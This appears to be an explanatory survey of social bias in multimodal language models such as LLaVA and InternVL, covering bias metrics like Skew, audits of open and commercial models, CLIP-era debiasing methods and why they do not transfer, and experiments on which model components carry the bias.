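# Reducing social bias in large autoregressive multimodal models

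## What is social bias in a multimodal language model, and how is it measured?

A multimodal language model takes in images as well as text and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Open examples include LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL, and commercial ones include GPT-5 and Claude. Many of the pictures given to these models show people, and the models' training data affects what they say about those people. In *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs*, Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-7B how many nurses were in a photograph of two nurses. It answered that there was one, a woman, with 96% confidence.

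*Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2023) defines social bias as disproportionate weight for or against a person or group, usually in a way people consider unfair. The unfairness concerns attributes that a model's decisions should not depend on, such as gender, race and age. In image research these are perceived attributes, meaning that an annotator looked at a face and picked a label, often from a list of two genders and seven races. Debiasing is any attempt to reduce the bias, and whether an attempt has worked depends a good deal on what one measures.

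### How an image becomes an answer

The model has three parts. An image encoder, usually a vision transformer, converts the picture into a list of feature vectors. A connector maps those vectors into the language model's word space. The language model then processes the image and word vectors as one sequence and generates text. According to Cheng and colleagues, LLaVA's connector projects image features directly into the word space, BLIP-2 puts a small module (the Q-Former) in between, and Qwen-VL uses a single layer of cross-attention.

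The language model is much larger than the image encoder. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (Girrbach, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 open models. Among them, LLaVA-1.5-7B combines an encoder of 0.3 billion parameters with a language model of 6.7 billion, and the 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6 has an encoder no larger than that. Retraining all the weights of such a model therefore mostly means retraining its language model.

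Write x_ins for the user's instruction, x_img for the image features, y for an answer of T tokens and θ for the model's weights. The probability of the whole answer is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$P(y_{1:T}\mid x_{ins},x_{img};\theta)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid y_{<t},x_{ins},x_{img};\theta)$$

Each factor is the chance of one token, given the image, the instruction and the tokens already written. The training objective, or loss, is the cross-entropy, which multimodal models inherit unchanged from text-only ones:

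$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid y_{<t},x_{ins},x_{img};\theta)$$

Suppose the training text has "nurse" at some position. If the model gave "nurse" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at 0.9 it adds only 0.11. Training adjusts θ to reduce the sum, first on large collections of images with captions and then on questions with model answers, a stage called visual instruction tuning. The formula doesn't refer to the person in the picture. If the training captions use "nurse" more often for women in scrubs than for men in scrubs, a model that uses gender to predict the word will have a lower loss than one that doesn't.

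### Three kinds of social bias

In stereotyped association, as in the nurse example, the model attaches a label such as an occupation, a trait or a level of education more readily to one group than to another. Most bias research on multimodal models is about this kind. Unequal accuracy means that the model makes more mistakes when it reads images of one group or answers questions from that group. Skewed depiction arises only in models that also produce images. For example, a model asked twenty times for a picture of a nurse may draw a woman every time.

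A model can avoid stereotyping people and still be less accurate for some groups. For example, it might decline every question about a stranger's character but misread medical scans from women more often than scans from men.

They also call for different standards of fairness. Lee and colleagues set out the two main ones. Demographic parity requires the model to give a positive answer at the same rate in every group. Equality of odds requires equal rates only among people whose true answer is the same, so a qualified woman and a qualified man have the same chance of a yes, as do an unqualified woman and an unqualified man. Demographic parity is a sensible test for stereotypes when a model is shown a photograph of a face and asked a question like "Is this person honest?" The usual objection to parity is that true rates may differ between groups, in which case equal rates force errors. This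 matters little here because the photograph holds no evidence either way, so there is no accuracy to lose. Diagnosis and exam questions have right answers, so researchers compare accuracy between groups instead. An equity-scaled score, for instance, reduces a model's overall accuracy score to account for gaps between groups.

### Modality bias is a separate problem

Researchers also use the word "debiasing" for work that has nothing to do with social groups. Modality bias is a model's tendency to rely on one kind of input and neglect the other, most often by ignoring the image and following language patterns. *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization* by Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) gives the example of a model that is asked whether a polar bear is white and relies on the fact that most bears are brown. *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models*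 by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) removed the image altogether, and LLaVA-1.5-7B still confidently named a colour for a fox that wasn't there. Text inside an image can also lead a model to ignore what the image depicts. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), six of seven models answered "Dog" in all 50 trials when shown a line drawing of a cat with "DOG" written across it.

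Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, put a number on it. They compare a model π_θ during training with the model π_ref from which that training started, and ask how much likelier the target answer y has become when the model sees only the text x:

$$B=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}$$

During the instruction tuning of LLaVA-1.5-7B, this text-only gain and the gain with the image present followed nearly the same curve, so the model could have learned most of what it learned at that stage without the images. This reliance on text isn't universal, since *Tri-PvP* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 strongly favours the image when sources conflict. *VTK-Bench* (2026) separates reliance on text that the user has just supplied from habits that the model learned in training.

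Reducing modality bias need not reduce social bias, or vice versa. A model that ignored images completely would have the worst possible modality bias, but it would treat men and women the same because every face would get the same answer. A model that identified gender from a face perfectly and said "nurse" because of it would be attending closely to the image, yet it would be socially biased. Cheng and colleagues tried an anti-hallucination method as a baseline for social debiasing on four models. Their score for under-represented groups improved in all four on one dataset and got worse in all four on another.

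### Skew

The most common score in fine-tuning studies of stereotypes comes from recruitment. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, devised it at LinkedIn to check ranked lists of job candidates. For a group a and a label c,

$$\text{Skew}_{a\mid c}=\ln\frac{\text{share of group } a \text{ among the people who get label } c}{\text{share that group } a \text{ should have}}$$

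Zero is fair. A positive value means the group gets the label too often, a negative value too seldom.

Suppose a set of photographs shows equally many men and women, all equally likely to be nurses. A model labels 80 people as nurses, and 56 of them are women. Women's share is 0.7 where 0.5 would be fair, so their Skew is ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34. For men it is ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.51. Both groups differ from the fair count of 40 by 16 people, but the negative value is larger in size because the logarithm is symmetric for ratios (double and half), not for differences. MaxSkew is the highest Skew of any group for a label, here 0.34, and measures the largest unfair advantage. MinSkew is the lowest, here −0.51, and measures the largest disadvantage. Cheng and colleagues average each over all labels, giving one pair of numbers per model. Geyik and colleagues define Skew with the natural logarithm, but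 the value they print for a halved share, −0.3, is the base-10 value. The natural logarithm gives −0.69.

A group's share of a label can't exceed 1, so its Skew can't exceed ln(1/fair share). This limit is ln 2 = 0.69 for two equal groups and ln 7 = 1.95 for seven equal groups, the number of races in much of this research. As a group's share approaches zero, its Skew approaches minus infinity, so the calculation needs some adjustment when nobody in the group gets the label.

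Some published figures exceed this ceiling. Cheng and colleagues built a dataset of about 60,000 synthetic images, which they describe as balanced over two genders, seven races and two age groups. In one table they give LLaVA-7B an average MaxSkew of 2.50 for personality labels, 2.22 for responsibility and 3.98 for education, all above the ceiling of 1.95. A Skew of 3.98 would require a group whose fair share was under 2%, but even the 28 combinations of gender, race and age would have 3.6% each. Their main results table gives the same model 1.48 on the same dataset, which can't be an average of the three figures because it is lower than all of them. Either the test images were less balanced than described or the computation didn't follow the definition. Comparisons between rows of one table may still be valid, but the absolute values deserve little weight.

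The prompt is also a problem, because it opens with "Based on the race, gender, and age of the face" and then asks which label fits. Part of the Skew may therefore come from models following the instruction to use those attributes.

A small sample can also produce a large Skew by chance. Suppose the model had labelled only 10 people as nurses, 7 of them women. The Skew would again be 0.34 and −0.51, but a fair model would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three. With 56 women out of 80, the chance is less than one in a thousand. MaxSkew and MinSkew are more vulnerable to this problem because they report only the extremes, and with many groups and few images, some group will always look favoured. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (2026) instead uses the average absolute distance of each group's probability from an even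 split, which would be 0.2 for the nurses. This score is never infinite, but it doesn't show which group is underrepresented.

All of these scores assume that the groups differ only in the attribute under study, which is rarely true of ordinary photographs. If the men in a collection wear suits more often, a model that favors suits will appear to favor men. One remedy is to use counterfactual images, which are sets of pictures that differ only in the social attributes of the person shown. Cheng tried to make such sets with an image generator. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) edits only the faces in real photographs, which keeps clothing and background fixed. Its 480 images cover six occupations and ten demographic groups. The other remedy is to keep pictures of real people and discard those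 that reveal too much.

### An audit of 22 open models

Girrbach and colleagues took the second route, in the widest test of open models from the 2023–24 generation. They tested 22 models with between 1 and 34 billion parameters. They drew 5,000 images from four public datasets, half of men and half of women, excluding children and teenagers and roughly balancing ethnicity where labels existed. They also dropped photographs in which a separate large model, InternVL2-40B, detected a recognisable job. Its classifications matched GPT-4V's in about 90% of nearly 6,000 test cases.

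Each model then answered multiple-choice questions about each person, with varied wording and the options "yes", "no" and "unsure" in varying order. The questions covered 20 personality traits, 21 work skills and 40 occupations, and were chosen so that they could not be answered from a face alone. The researchers used the probability that the model gave to "yes" instead of counting its answers. They averaged this probability over the women and over the men, and compared the two means with a two-sample t-test. A gap with p below 0.001 counted as bias. A model's bias score is the share of traits, skills or occupations with such a gap.

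Results were most uniform for traits. In nearly every model, more than 60% of traits had a significant gap, and in Bunny-8B and BakLLaVA 95% did. (According to the main text, every model was above 65%, but the appendix lists the tiny MobileVLM-1.7B at about 15%.) The models associated "moody", "arrogant" and "stubborn" with men, and "friendly", "creative" and "generous" with women. They also associated more of the skills with women; only "lead" and "work under pressure" were consistently associated with men. The share of skills with a significant gap varied enormously, from 10% in LLaVA-RLHF-7B to 95% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, even though both are built on the same language model.

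The associations followed gender stereotypes, linking construction workers, carpenters and mechanics with men, and hairdressers, nurses and secretaries with women. For the InternVL2 and Bunny models, the gaps across all 40 occupations had a rank correlation above 0.7 with the proportion of women in those jobs in the United States. Some of the newest and most capable models in the audit showed the most bias on this test. InternVL2-4B, 8B and 26B had significant gaps in more than 80% of occupations, and the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 had them in 80%. Most of the older LLaVA-1.5 family and most MobileVLM models stayed under 40%. Age and ability don't fully explain the differences, since the two LLaVA-1.6 models that use Vicuna as their language model were also among the less biased.

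A score of 80% doesn't show how large the gaps are, because it counts every statistically detectable gap, and with this many images even very small gaps are detectable. At 2,500 images per gender, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation passes the test. If a model's "yes" probability typically varies by 0.10 from one image to the next, that means a gap of 0.009, such as 50.0% for men and 50.9% for women. Within a single source of 1,000 images, the threshold would be about 0.02. False positives are not a concern at p below 0.001 with only 81 items per model. However, a model with steady answers and tiny gaps can score higher than an erratic one with large gaps. Some of the apparent rise in bias among better models could therefore come from steadier answers, though the match with employment figures is hard to explain that way. Girrbach and colleagues use this score to judge their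 debiasing method, but any such method can lower the score either by shrinking the gaps or by making the answers noisier.

There is some evidence that the gaps also appear in the models' answers. When the researchers counted only the answers that each model would give, nine of the ten most gendered occupations stayed on the list. But a model can also have a high score without ever giving a stereotyped answer, because the test measures the probability of "yes" even when the model prefers another answer. InternVL2-26B preferred "unsure" on 57% of prompts, more than any other model, and still had significant gaps in over 80% of occupations.

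### When models decline to answer

That reticence has since become normal. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, sampled 300 of Girrbach's prompts and checked newer models' responses by hand. InternVL3.5-38B declined or said it was unsure on 71% of them, Qwen2.5-VL-32B on 90% and GPT-5 on 97%. Researchers can still examine the probabilities behind an open model's answers, but commercial models generally don't expose them, so the old audit can measure very little in GPT-5.

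Hirota and colleagues therefore attached a face as the user's own photo and, instead of asking about the person, set an unrelated task: write a story about an imaginary character, explain a technical term, or answer an exam question. Refusals fell to zero, and the output varied with the face in all 20 models. Male users got stories about mechanics and female users got stories about nurses. On the story task, the gender score, which runs from 0 to 100, was 14.5 for GPT-5 and 48.0 for InternVL3.5-14B. For two groups, those scores correspond to average splits of about 57 to 43 and 74 to 26.

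The exam questions test for unequal accuracy, and the evidence for that is weaker. GPT-5 gets nine questions in ten right, so its gender score of 0.50 means a gap of less than one question in a hundred, which chance could easily produce. Molmo-7B's score of 3.44 is harder to attribute to chance.

Neither size nor general ability reliably explained the results. Among open models, larger ones showed more racial bias in stories but about the same gender bias. Scores on the three tasks were almost uncorrelated (−0.11 to 0.21), so a model that appears fair on exam questions may still assign jobs by gender in a story.

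## Why do methods built for CLIP not carry over to models that generate text?

Several methods for reducing social bias in image-and-text models predate LLaVA. Researchers built them for CLIP, a contrastive encoder that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP doesn't generate text. It turns an image and a sentence into vectors and scores how similar they are. LLaVA uses CLIP's image half as its image encoder, but none of the three methods described here works on such a model without changes. The usual explanation for this is only partly right.

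### How CLIP learns and how it ranks faces

Radford and colleagues introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They first tried predicting the text, then found that a contrastive objective was four times as efficient.

Training proceeds in batches of N images with their N captions. Write v_i for the vector of image i and t_j for the vector of caption j, both scaled to length 1, so that their dot product is their cosine similarity. The first half of the loss compares each image with every caption in the batch:

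$$L_{\text{image-to-text}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v_i\cdot t_j/\tau)}$$

The second half compares each caption with every image in the same way, and CLIP's loss is the average of the two halves. The temperature τ sets how much small differences in similarity count. Suppose a batch has two image-caption pairs and the temperature is 0.01. If an image has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with the other, the fraction is 0.993 and the image adds 0.007 to the loss. If both similarities are 0.30, the fraction is 0.5 and the image adds 0.69.

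Anything that helps CLIP match images with their captions lowers this loss, including stereotypes. For example, if derogatory text often accompanies pictures of women, CLIP will learn to associate women with negative sentiment (*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, 2025).

To search a collection of images, CLIP converts a query such as "a photo of a CEO" into a vector and ranks the images by their similarity to it. Bias shows up as a skewed ranking. According to Lee and colleagues, an image search for "CEO" that favoured men was among the errors that first drew public attention to the problem. CLIP's results for that query also favour men.

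The standard test uses FairFace, a collection of face photographs labeled by gender, race and age. Its evaluation set has 10,954 faces, about half of them men. Researchers enter neutral queries, take the 1,000 highest-ranked faces for each, compute MaxSkew and multiply it by 100. With two genders, the score can't exceed 69. ViT-B/16, a common version of CLIP, scores 33.7 on queries about occupations, which corresponds to about 70% of the top faces being one gender.

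### Learned prompts and an adversary

Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, froze both of CLIP's encoders and trained only two extra prompt vectors, which they placed in front of every query. They used ten queries of the form "a photo of a smart person", with pairs of adjectives such as good and evil or lawful and criminal, so each face had ten similarity scores. A small classifier, the adversary, predicted the gender of the face from these ten scores alone. They trained the adversary to predict correctly and the two vectors to make it fail. If no classifier can do better than chance, the scores hold no information about gender, so the scores for "smart" can't be systematically higher for men or for women.

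There is a trivial way to defeat the adversary, which is to give every image the same score for every query. That would make CLIP useless, so Berg and colleagues added CLIP's original contrastive loss, computed on ordinary captioned photographs. The prompt vectors minimise

$$-L_{adv}+\lambda L_{itc}$$

where L_adv is the adversary's error, L_itc is the contrastive loss and λ sets the balance. (The paper prints a plus sign before L_adv, but its text says that the prompts maximise the adversary's error.) The second term proved necessary. With the adversary alone, the bias scores fell by 69–80% but ordinary performance dropped by up to 25%. With both terms, bias fell by 52–65% and performance changed by between −1% and +3%.

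### Projecting gender out of the query

Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, needed no training and no labelled images. They encoded prompts that name the unwanted attribute, such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", and placed the resulting vectors in the columns of a matrix A. The projection

$$P_0=I-A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$$

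removes from any text vector z everything that lies in the space spanned by those columns. The debiased query is P₀z.

Projecting out the space spanned by gendered prompts can remove more than gender. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with prompts that name an occupation. Suppose the vector for "a photo of a female doctor" is d + g and the one for "a photo of a male doctor" is d − g, where d stands for "doctor" and g for gender. Their sum is 2d, so the space they span includes d, and the projection removes "doctor" along with gender. The difference between the two vectors is 2g, which contains only gender, so Lian and colleagues use differences instead.

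Chuang and colleagues used differences too, but as a correction to P₀. They collected pairs of prompts that should mean the same once gender is gone, such as those for the male and the female doctor, and looked for a matrix that stays close to P₀ while bringing the members of each pair together. Write δ_k for the difference between the two vectors of pair k, n for the number of pairs and λ for how strongly the pairs are drawn together. The answer then has a closed form:

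$$P^{*}=P_0\Big(I+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\delta_k\delta_k^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

Multiplying by the inverse shrinks a vector's components along the directions in which the pairs differ. For a single pair whose vectors are 0.1 apart, with λ = 1,000, the component along that difference shrinks to one eleventh of its original size.

When CLIP ViT-L/14 labelled hair as blond or dark in photographs of celebrities, its lowest accuracy for any combination of gender and hair colour was 72.8%. Projection alone lowered this to 71.1%, while the corrected version raised it to 76.1%. On FairFace, the corrected version reduced gender MaxSkew from 20.6 to 10.2 in the smaller ViT-B/32, but only from 20.6 to 20.0 in ViT-L/14.

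### A layer that neutralises the query

Projection removes gender even when the user has asked for it, as in "a photo of a female doctor", and adversarial training needs images with gender labels. Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed *SANER* to avoid both problems.

SANER adds a small network r after CLIP's text encoder and leaves the encoder itself alone. Training starts from an ordinary caption such as "A woman is eating salad". A word list turns it into a neutral version ("A person is eating salad") and into one version for each group ("A woman…", "A man…"). The network then adjusts the neutral caption's vector z:

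$$h=z+r(z)$$

This is a residual layer, which adds the network's output to the original vector instead of replacing it. The main loss is the standard deviation of the cosine similarities between h and the group versions. For two genders, that is half the difference between h's similarities to the "woman" and "man" versions, so the loss is zero when the neutral caption is equally close to both. Two further losses keep the vectors near their original values and preserve the match between images and captions. The gendered sentences come from editing text, so nobody has to label faces. Hirota and colleagues trained the layer on 170,624 captioned photographs of everyday scenes.

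### Results on FairFace

*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares the three methods on CLIP ViT-B/16. The figures are gender MaxSkew times 100, and lower is better.

| Method | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 22.9 | 33.7 | 19.5 | 33.8 |
| Learned prompts | 12.3 | 29.9 | 20.0 | not given |
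| Projection | 15.4 | 37.4 | 15.0 | 52.0 |
| Residual layer (SANER) | 8.9 | 14.5 | 7.7 | not given |

Projection made two of the four scores worse. The favoured gender's share of the top 1,000 faces rose from about 70% to about 84% on the stereotype queries, and from 70% to 73% on occupations. Racial bias also got worse. Hirota and colleagues measured an increase from 57.4 to 75.3 on occupation queries, meaning the most favoured of seven races rose from about 25% of the top faces to about 30%, where an even share would be 14%. The effect depends on the images, though. On a second collection of 4,934 natural photographs, projection reduced gender bias for occupations from 18.7 to 13.6.

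The learned prompts raised the score on activities from 19.5 to 20.0, a change too small to mean much. When An and colleagues reran the method, the score fell from 19.8 to 19.3. The prompts helped a great deal with adjectives and little with anything else, which is more telling because Berg and colleagues had trained them on ten adjectives. SANER learned from a far wider range of sentences and improved all three of its available scores. It also barely lowered accuracy in ordinary image classification, from 65.4% to 65.2%. With the learned prompts, accuracy was 64.1%.

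### What a generating model lacks

All three methods change the text side of CLIP, either by putting vectors in front of the query or by altering the vector that comes out of the text encoder. According to An and colleagues, who tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2-8B, neither model has a separate text encoder. The user's question enters the language model as a series of word vectors, and no step condenses it into a single vector for comparison with the image. Chuang's matrix and SANER's layer therefore have no such vector to modify.

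The two models also use different image representations. CLIP summarises a picture in one pooled vector. LLaVA-1.5 splits a 336 by 336 pixel picture into 24 rows of 24 patches. It takes all 576 patch vectors from the second-to-last layer of CLIP's image encoder and passes them to the connector, without using the pooled vector. Removing all gender information from the pooled vector would therefore not change what the language model receives.

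Multimodal language models also lack a similarity score that can be equalised. CLIP represents the association between a face and "nurse" as a single number, which a debiasing method can require to be the same for men and women. In a multimodal language model, the association is spread over a sequence of token probabilities and can be expressed in many ways. Even if training made "nurse" equally likely for men and women after the words "This person is a", the model could still write "This person works in a hospital" more often for women.

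The language model also has its own associations, learned from a large amount of text in which nurses are women. Even if the image encoder passed on nothing about occupations, it would still pass on that the person looks like a woman, and the language model could infer "nurse" from that. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) offers some evidence that this matters. Correcting only the image encoder closed CLIP's gender gap on one test, but in PaliGemma2, a Google model that generates text, more of the bias was on the text side.

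Removing gender from the image features would be a crude solution, because a multimodal language model often needs it. For example, a user may ask what the woman on the left is holding. An image search with a gender-neutral query doesn't need this information, so removing it does little harm there. It does more harm in image generation when the prompt specifies gender. Hirota and colleagues prompted the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of women in various occupations. All of the original model's pictures showed a woman, but only 58% did when Chuang's projection was applied.

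### Is the training objective the obstacle?

Cheng and colleagues give a simpler reason. They write that the methods for CLIP "cannot be utilized for these models due to the divergent training objectives", since multimodal language models learn to predict the next token instead of matching images with captions. They didn't test this claim, and their experiments include none of the methods for CLIP.

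The losses used by Berg and SANER can't be computed for a model that produces no similarity scores. Berg's adversary takes these scores as input, and the contrastive term that keeps them from collapsing needs scores for every pairing of N images with N captions. SANER's main loss measures the spread of cosine similarities.

Projection and SANER both reduce bias in Stable Diffusion, even though it is trained to remove noise from images rather than contrastively. Stable Diffusion reads its prompts through a CLIP text encoder, so an edit to that encoder's output reaches the generator. Chuang and colleagues applied their correction, without P₀, to occupations they hadn't used to compute it. According to human annotators, the average gender split went from roughly 83/17 to roughly 76/24. In Hirota and colleagues' test, the split was about 86/14 in the original model, 83/17 with projection and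 78/22 with SANER. These gains are modest, but they show that a method can carry over to a model with a different training objective if that model uses the part the method edits.

CLIP-CAP is a closer test because it generates text. It writes captions by giving CLIP's image vector to GPT-2, an early language model that predicts one token at a time. Jung, Jang and Wang (2024), in *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks*, trained a classifier to predict gender from that vector and found the entries it relied on most. They couldn't delete these entries because GPT-2's input must have a fixed length, so they replaced them with average values from faces whose gender the classifier predicted with low confidence. One caption changed from "A woman in a wetsuit surfing on a wave" to "A person on a surfboard in the water". Overall, the method reduced gender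 bias in the captions without retraining CLIP or GPT-2.

CLIP-CAP is an easy case, however. It uses the single pooled vector that LLaVA doesn't use, and the test was whether captions gave people the wrong gender, a narrower problem than stereotyping. Evidence of this kind is also scarce. Lian and colleagues compared recent methods for CLIP and recorded whether each worked for classification, retrieval and image generation, but not for text generation.

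### What can still be used

Edits to the image encoder are the best candidates for carrying over, because both kinds of model have one. The additive residual learner of Seth and colleagues, an earlier method for CLIP, subtracts a learned correction from the image vector so that an adversary can't guess the person's gender. In LLaVA it would have to correct 576 patch vectors. Correcting each one separately might not be enough, since the language model processes them together and could combine faint clues from hair, face and clothing. Still, An and colleagues used one type of image-encoder edit on CLIP, LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2-8B, and it reduced gender bias in all three.

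Berg's adversary could take a model's probabilities of "yes" on Girrbach and colleagues' fixed list of questions as input instead of similarity scores, and the ordinary next-token loss could replace the contrastive one. But the two vectors trained for CLIP would be useless, so this would mean training a new method from scratch. It would also cover only answers that fit the fixed format.

Projection can also be applied to models that generate text, but it loses a mathematical guarantee. CLIP's last step is a dot product between the query and image vectors. If the query vector has no component along a direction a, then the image vector's component along a is multiplied by zero and can't affect the score. (Other parts of the image vector may still correlate with gender, which is one possible reason for the poor results in the table.) In a language model, the edited vector passes through dozens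 more layers, which transform it nonlinearly and mix it with other vectors. Those layers can reconstruct gender from what the projection left behind, so removing a direction at one point doesn't ensure that the answer is independent of it. Models that generate text do have directions of this kind, and *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* uses one for each social group to steer a model while it runs.

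Measuring bias in the encoder also reveals less about bias in the output when a model generates text, because more steps separate the encoder's vectors from the answer. In retrieval, *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that bias in the vectors of CLIP and BLIP-2 correlated closely with skewed search results. For other tasks, Lee and colleagues point to many studies in which bias in a model's vectors didn't carry through to its output. A correction that lowers MaxSkew in CLIP's rankings therefore needs to be tested again on the answers that LLaVA writes.

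## Where does the bias come from: a part of the model, its data or its original training objective?

When LLaVA calls a woman in plain clothes a nurse, the stereotype may come from its image encoder or its language model. It may also originate in the data or the objective used to train either part. Researchers have tested these possibilities by changing one part of a finished model and by comparing models with different original training.

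### Retraining one part at a time

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-7B on their counterfactual images, updating either the language model, the visual part or the whole model. Average MaxSkew fell from 1.48 before tuning to 0.98 with the language model alone, 1.00 with the visual part alone and 0.81 with the whole model.

The difference of 0.02 between the two partial versions is too small to attribute the bias to either part, especially without a measure of variation between runs. The two corrections also overlap. Tuning the language model alone reduced bias by 0.50 and tuning the visual part alone reduced it by 0.48, but tuning both reduced it by only 0.68, not the roughly 0.98 expected if each part held its own share of the bias. A stereotyped answer requires the encoder to pass on information about gender and the language model to use it, so training either part can prevent the answer,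 even if the bias arose elsewhere.

Cheng and colleagues took the result as a reason to tune every part of the model. They also warned that correcting a single part might damage general ability, but they gave no benchmark scores for models corrected this way.

*Freeze and Reveal* applied the same idea to two models and got opposite results. The researchers selected captioned photographs of celebrities who don't fit gender stereotypes of appearance, judging by ratings for fringe, beard, smile, glasses and age. They fine-tuned either the text side or the image side of each model on these pictures and froze everything else. They then tested the models on VisoGender, a set of photographs of people in various occupations, where the model has to identify a person's gender. Some pictures show one person and others show two. The gender gap is the difference between the accuracy for men and the accuracy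 for women. The table gives average accuracy in brackets after each gap.

| Model and test | Before tuning | Text side only | Image side only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, one person | 0.06 (0.94) | 0.05 (0.94) | 0.00 (0.97) | 0.00 (0.97) |
| CLIP, two people | 0.30 (0.56) | 0.17 (0.57) | 0.08 (0.58) | 0.07 (0.63) |
| PaliGemma2, one person | 0.33 (0.63) | 0.01 (0.99) | 0.03 (0.40) | 0.01 (0.97) |
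| PaliGemma2, two people | 0.45 (0.68) | 0.07 (0.75) | 0.18 (0.56) | 0.10 (0.81) |

(One starting figure is doubtful. CLIP's accuracies on pictures of two people, 0.41 for men and 0.65 for women, imply a gap of 0.24, not 0.30.)

The researchers concluded that CLIP's image encoder is more biased than its text encoder, and that the reverse is true for PaliGemma2. The result is fairly clear for CLIP, but less so for PaliGemma2. Tuning PaliGemma2's image side closed the one-person gap almost as well as tuning its text side, but accuracy fell to 0.40, which is worse than guessing. A gap also closes when a model fails equally often on men and women, so the evidence that the text side is more biased comes mostly from the difference in accuracy.

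The untuned PaliGemma2 recognised men in one-person pictures only 46% of the time, and text-side tuning raised this to 98%. But the model may simply have learned to name a person's gender, since the tuning captions contain phrases such as "this man in his eighties". Size may also matter. The text side has 2.5 billion parameters and the image side 0.5 billion, which the researchers suggest as a reason why text-side tuning did more. The test also measures unequal accuracy, not stereotyping.

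A second method, which needed only a third of the training data, ranked the two sides in the same order for both models. It worked less well overall, and with only the text side tuned, CLIP's two-person gap was 0.37, larger than before. The third method computed how CLIP's weights change when it trains on stereotypical examples and subtracted part of that change. This left CLIP's average accuracy between 6% and 46%, too low for the gaps to be meaningful.

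Swapping the language model is another way to test its influence. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* audited 22 open models and found that the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 had significant gender gaps in 72% of occupations when built on the language model Mistral, but was among the less biased models when built on Vicuna. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the difference to the language model, which is plausible because the two versions come from the same series and are the same size. The comparison doesn't show whether the language models' original training text or their later training accounts for the difference, because Mistral and Vicuna differ in both.

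### Switching off "social neurons"

An and colleagues edited the encoder's output features without changing the weights. Deleting the entries of a feature vector that carry gender also removes other information, because a single entry usually reflects several unrelated concepts. Their method, DebiasLens, therefore first converts the vector into a much longer one in which, ideally, each entry stands for one concept.

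A sparse autoencoder does the conversion. It is a small network that turns a feature vector v into a list of activations z, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild v from them:

$$z=\sigma\big(W_{enc}^{\top}(v-b_1)\big),\qquad \hat v=W_{dec}^{\top}z+b_2$$

The matrices W and the offsets b are learned, σ is a function that sets negative values to zero, and v̂ is the reconstruction. Each entry of z is a "neuron" of the autoencoder, not of the original model. The list z is eight times as long as v, so 1,024 features become 8,192 neurons, of which about 20 are active for any one input. The main training loss is

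$$L=\sum_{m\in M}\big\lVert v-W_{dec}^{\top}z_{1:m}\big\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. An and colleagues sum it over several values of m, the number of neurons the reconstruction may use, so that the autoencoder learns both broad and detailed features. The second term penalises activity, which keeps most neurons at zero. For the image encoder, they train the autoencoder on the face photographs in FairFace, without the labels for gender, race or age.

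The next step, the search for "social neurons", uses the labels. For each group, the researchers list the neurons that are active in at least 90% of its images, then remove any that also pass this threshold for another group. From the rest, they choose the neuron with the highest average activation. Under this rule, a neuron active for 95% of women and 92% of men would be removed, but one active for 91% of women and 89% of men would remain a candidate for women, even though it barely distinguishes the two groups.

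When the model runs, DebiasLens sets the chosen neurons to zero, rebuilds the feature vector and mixes the result with the original:

$$v'=\alpha\hat v+(1-\alpha)v$$

The mixing weight α is needed because the autoencoder learned from cropped faces and reconstructs other things poorly. At α = 0 the model is unchanged, and at α = 1 it receives only the reconstruction. An and colleagues chose 0.6 for their main experiments.

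At that setting, InternVL2-8B answered significantly differently for men and women on 40–50% fewer questions. The table gives An and colleagues' results at other settings. The bias score is the share of traits, skills and occupations with a significant gender gap, and MME is a test of general visual ability.

| α | LLaVA-1.5-7B, bias score | LLaVA-1.5-7B, MME | InternVL2-8B, MME |
|---|---|---|---|
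| 0 | 62% | 1,440 | 2,184 |
| 0.4 | 53% | 1,496 | 2,170 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 1,454 | 2,095 |
| 0.8 | 48% | 1,360 | 2,049 |
| 1.0 | 41% | 1,152 | 1,963 |

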